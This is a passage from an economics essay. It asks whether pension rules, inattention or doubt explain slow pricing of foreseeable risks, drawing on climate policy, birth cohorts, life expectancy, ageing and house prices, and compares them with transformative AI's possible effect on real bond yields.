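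Requiring pension funds to run a scenario doesn't guarantee that the scenario is realistic. In 2023 the think tank Carbon Tracker published a study by the economist Steve Keen, which found that pension funds had told members that warming of 2 to 4.3°C would barely affect their portfolios. The funds' consultants had relied on economic models that Keen considered badly flawed. A board required to run a transformative AI scenario would have the same problem if its consultant's model allowed growth to rise by only half a percentage point.

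American rules have changed direction several times. In November 2020 the Labor Department, under President Trump, required ERISA fiduciaries to choose investments only on "pecuniary" factors, those likely to have a material effect on risk or return. Climate risk could still qualify, but fiduciaries had reason to worry that they would have to prove it. The Biden administration said in March 2021 that it wouldn't enforce the rule, and in late 2022 replaced it with one under which relevant factors may include climate change. Congress voted to overturn the new rule, but Biden vetoed the resolution. In May 2025, with Trump back in office, the department told an appeals court that it would stop defending the 2022 rule and write another.

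Voluntary climate alliances grew and shrank over the same years. The Net Zero Asset Managers initiative began in December 2020. Its members promised to work towards portfolios with net-zero emissions by 2050, and at its peak they managed about $57 trillion. Republican officials in several states argued that such groups might break competition law. Vanguard left the initiative in 2022, and BlackRock left in January 2025, days before it suspended its work. JPMorgan's and State Street's asset management arms had already left Climate Action 100+, which presses companies to cut emissions. An alliance of insurers lost most of its large members in 2023 and closed in 2024.

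### Did prices change when the rules did?

The extra return that American investors required from high-carbon companies rose after the 2015 Paris Agreement, in which governments promised to limit warming, but the rise seems to have had more to do with oil than with climate policy. Standard tests put it at about 1.2 percentage points on shares and 0.34 on bonds. *Beyond Brown* (Shi and Zhang, 2026) found that it began about 18 months before the agreement, as the oil price collapsed. When the paper separated oil, gas and mining companies from other polluters, the rise for the others shrank to 0.06 points on bonds and was no longer statistically significant on shares. Day by day, the premium moved with news about oil and not with news about climate policy.

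In Europe, by contrast, companies with a strong environmental record had lower returns just after the Paris Agreement. *Propensity score with factor loadings* (2025) attributes this to investors accepting lower returns from companies they considered safer. Both findings may hold, since Europe already charged companies for emissions and the United States as a whole did not. But the agreement changed expectations about government policy and did not change trustees' duties, so it is a better test of whether prices respond to climate policy than of whether investment rules slow that response.

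Markwat and his colleagues provide the most useful evidence for the years after 2019, when the rules on trustees changed. They compared the cost of capital of high and low emitters within the same industries and found that the gap widened in the first years after the Paris Agreement but has stayed largely stable since 2019. During that time the Labor Department changed its position four times, and alliances managing tens of trillions of dollars formed and retreated. If trustees' rules had been holding back a large repricing, the gap should have changed at some point.

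This isn't a controlled experiment. The rules changed so often that a cautious trustee may have waited for them to settle, and a yearly estimate of the cost of capital would miss a small effect. Private American plans also own only part of the market. Crosignani and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Berk and Van Binsbergen, which concluded that at current participation levels, selling polluters' shares is unlikely to change those companies' long-term cost of capital much. The effect could be larger if investors respond as weakly to prices as Gabaix and Koijen estimated.

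Rules can move prices when they change who may trade. In 2021 Texas barred its cities from using banks that, in the state's view, boycotted energy or firearms companies, and several of the largest municipal bond underwriters left the market. The economists Daniel Garrett and Ivan Ivanov estimated that Texan borrowers paid an extra $303 million to $532 million in interest on $32 billion of bonds sold in the first eight months after the ban. Funding rules can also move prices because they change what pension funds buy, and the Danish and Dutch reforms moved yields. The American rules on climate changed only what trustees could consider, and most trustees seem to have kept the same shares.

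### Toys, school buses and nursing homes

The number of six-year-olds a country will have in five years is predictable, because those children have already been born. *Demographics and Industry Returns* (DellaVigna and Pollet, 2007) uses this predictability to test how far ahead investors look. It draws on surveys of what households of different ages buy to forecast how the changing age mix would alter demand for the products of 48 American industries, from children's books to funerals. The results are clearest for the 20 industries most sensitive to age.

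If investors use all the available information, a baby boom should raise the share prices of school-bus makers in the year of the births, and shareholders should then earn ordinary returns while the children grow up. DellaVigna and Pollet found that forecast demand growth over the next five years didn't predict returns, as one would expect if prices already included it. But forecast growth five to ten years ahead did predict them. Each extra percentage point of yearly growth in that later period was associated with a return 5 to 10 percentage points higher in the coming year.

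Their explanation is that investors look about five years ahead and use rough rules for anything later. If so, a baby boom affects share prices once the extra demand is within five years, and investors who saw it earlier make a profit. Stock analysts' forecasts fit this explanation. In 1990, 96% of the companies in a large database had at least one profit forecast for two years ahead, 47% had one for three years ahead and fewer than 10% had one for five years ahead. The database had no yearly forecasts beyond five years.

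DellaVigna and Pollet found that buying the industries with good long-term demographics and selling the others earned about 6% a year more than their market risk would justify between 1974 and 2003. The profit was higher in industries dominated by a few companies, where new competitors couldn't easily take a share of the extra demand. But from 1939 it was only 4% a year, which could be chance. The main result also weakened when they allowed for shocks that hit every industry in the same year.

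They considered whether managers ignored demographics because clients judge them over short periods. They thought this unlikely, because the strategy earned high returns even within a year. They may have dismissed career risk too quickly. Their figures imply that the strategy's returns swung by about 15% a year, so a manager who relied on it alone had about a one-in-five chance of being behind after three years. Those odds are still far better than the odds on an early bet on an AI boom. A funding or capital rule also seems unlikely to have stopped anyone from buying shares in toy makers.

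### Longer lives and pension promises

Pension plans have a direct reason to forecast how long people will live, but for decades they forecast badly. The International Monetary Fund reported in 2012 that past official projections had underestimated life expectancy by about three years on average. It calculated that if members of private American plans lived three years longer than expected, the plans' liabilities would rise by about 9%.

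A rule did cause some of the delay in this case. In October 2014 the US Society of Actuaries published new life tables. A man aged 65 could expect to live to 86.6 and a woman to 88.8, which were 2 and 2.4 years longer than in the tables for 2000. The society expected the change to raise many private plans' liabilities by 4–8%. Companies soon began to use the new tables in their accounts, but their legal minimum contributions depended on tables prescribed by the tax authority, which didn't update them until 2018. For about three years, employers could therefore legally fund pensions for shorter lives than their own accounts assumed.

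Actuaries then had to lower their projections. Improvements in British life expectancy slowed sharply after about 2011, and a single 2019 update to the projections that most British schemes use cut life expectancy at 65 by about six months. A plan that had reacted fully to the earlier trend would have set aside too much, so slow recognition protected some plans, though nobody had intended it to.

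AI could change these forecasts if it speeds up medical research. In 2026 the British pension consultancy Hymans Robertson wrote in *Artificial intelligence, real risks* that it had seen no effect so far on the value that schemes put on their promises. The plan in the earlier example, with a 95% hedge, would have assets of $684 million and liabilities of $562 million after real yields jumped to 6%. If members also lived three years longer, the liabilities would rise to about $613 million and the plan would still be 112% funded. If they lived ten years longer, the liabilities would rise to roughly $730 million, more than the plan's assets. Interest-rate hedges don't protect against longer lives.

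### Ageing and the real interest rate

Ageing also affects bond prices. People who expect a long retirement save more, and a smaller workforce needs less new equipment, both of which lower real yields. Carvalho, Ferrero and Nechio estimated in 2016 that ageing had lowered the real interest rate in rich countries by about 1.5 percentage points between 1990 and 2014. Economists at the Federal Reserve put the effect in the United States since 1980 at about 1.25 points.

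Most of the people involved were already alive in 1990, so bond investors could have seen much of this coming. If they had expected the short-term rate to fall steadily by 1.5 points over 24 years, they would have bought 30-year bonds at a yield about 0.9 points below the short-term rate at the time. But American 10-year inflation-linked bonds yielded more than 4% in early 2000, and by 2012 their yield was below zero. Some of that fall came from the 2008 financial crisis and central banks' bond purchases, so its size doesn't prove that investors had overlooked ageing.

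They also had no agreed forecast to act on, because the estimates of 1.25 and 1.5 points appeared after yields had fallen. Poterba (2001) looked for a link between the age of the population and returns on shares and bonds in the United States, Canada and Britain, and found little robust evidence of one. He noted that a few decades of data contain too few independent changes in age structure for a strong test. Economists still disagree about how ageing will affect real rates. Charles Goodhart and Manoj Pradhan argued in 2020 that it will now raise them, because retired people spend their savings.

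If anything, pension rules probably made bond yields reflect ageing sooner, because plans in an older population have more pension promises to match with long bonds.

### The house-price crash that didn't come

In 1989 the economists Gregory Mankiw and David Weil forecast that real American house prices would fall by 47% by 2007. They used the 1970 census to measure housing demand by age, and found that it rose steeply between 20 and 30 and declined slowly after 40. Prices had risen in the 1970s and 1980s as the baby boomers reached their twenties and thirties. Mankiw and Weil expected prices to fall because the much smaller generation that followed would need fewer homes.

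By 2007 real house prices had risen by roughly half, and even after the crash they fell only to about their late-1980s level. The number of young adults fell as predicted, but the predicted link from population to prices was wrong. Critics pointed out within two years that older people in 1970 lived in modest homes partly because their generation had been poorer all its life. The boomers were richer and didn't move to smaller homes at 40. Builders can also build less when demand slows, which supports prices.

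A family that rented from 1989 onward, planning to buy cheaply later, would have lost a great deal of money. Anyone who saw house prices rise in the 1990s and concluded that buyers were ignoring public data on births would have had the data right but misjudged its effect on prices. Similarly, even if transformative AI arrives on schedule, real yields may not move as the Ramsey rule predicts.

### How transformative AI compares

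| | Rising seas and homes | Birth cohorts and industries | Transformative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty | Direction clear, speed disputed | Very high once children are born | Experts dispute both arrival and effects |
| Horizon | Decades to more than a century | 5 to 10 years | A few years to several decades |
| Past data | Floods, tides and house sales | Censuses and surveys since the 1930s | No earlier case of 30% growth |
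| How a bet pays | Selling the home early | Profit within a year, on average | Sudden extinction pays nothing, and a boom pays best if yields move early |
| Main owners of the exposed assets | Households and mortgage lenders | Shareholders of all kinds | For long bonds, foreign investors, central banks, funds and insurers |

Cohort sizes were the easiest of these risks to forecast, but prices still lagged by several years. This does not necessarily mean that a far less certain event such as transformative AI is badly underpriced, because investors had good reason to estimate the number of children in 2004 and have less reason to agree on an estimate for AI. Investors who leave out an event that nobody can date may be making a judgement about its likelihood.

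If bond investors looked only five years ahead, as DellaVigna and Pollet think shareholders do, a boom that might begin in ten years would have no effect on yields today. A 20% chance of it would add about 0.75 percentage points to the 30-year real yield, but only in around five years, when the boom was close enough for investors to consider. Anybody who expects transformative AI within five years can't use this short-sightedness to explain a low yield now. The five-year limit also comes from forecasts of company profits, while bond investors see growth forecasts for ten years ahead.

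Pension rules could more plausibly distort the pricing of transformative AI than the pricing of rising seas or demographic change. Pension plans own few homes, and no rule required them to own or avoid toy makers, but funding rules do push some plans into long bonds. However, those rules applied long before anybody worried about AI.

### Rules, inattention or doubt

A delay caused by a rule should shrink when the rule changes and be concentrated among the investors or prices that the rule covers. The mortgage case fits this pattern, since the law prevents Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac from using information they have. The old American life tables also fit, since they stayed in the funding rules after companies had stopped using them in their accounts. The carbon evidence doesn't fit well, because the cost-of-capital gap hardly changed while the rules on trustees changed.

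When inattention causes slow pricing, prices respond once someone makes public information easier to see, as with the flood labels, or once an event is near enough for analysts to forecast. Drought and birth cohorts fit this pattern, though the drought result rests on a small sample. Inattention is a poor explanation for any slow pricing of transformative AI in 2026, because share and bond prices already respond to AI news, but some investors may still leave extreme outcomes out of their models.

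Researchers can detect doubt about climate risk in house prices because homes sell locally, so they can check whether prices differ between counties that worry about climate change and counties that don't. A government bond has one price worldwide, which doesn't show how much believers and sceptics disagree. The best substitute is the Wall Street growth forecasts described earlier, which mostly point to doubt.

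Doubt and rules can also reinforce each other, because a board that must take advice depends on what its consultants think likely. Britain's climate reporting rules made boards look at climate scenarios, but many of the consultants' models showed almost no loss. In a 2026 paper, Hymans Robertson advises trustees to test their portfolios under different paths for growth, inflation and interest rates as AI develops, and to diversify rather than try to predict winners and losers.
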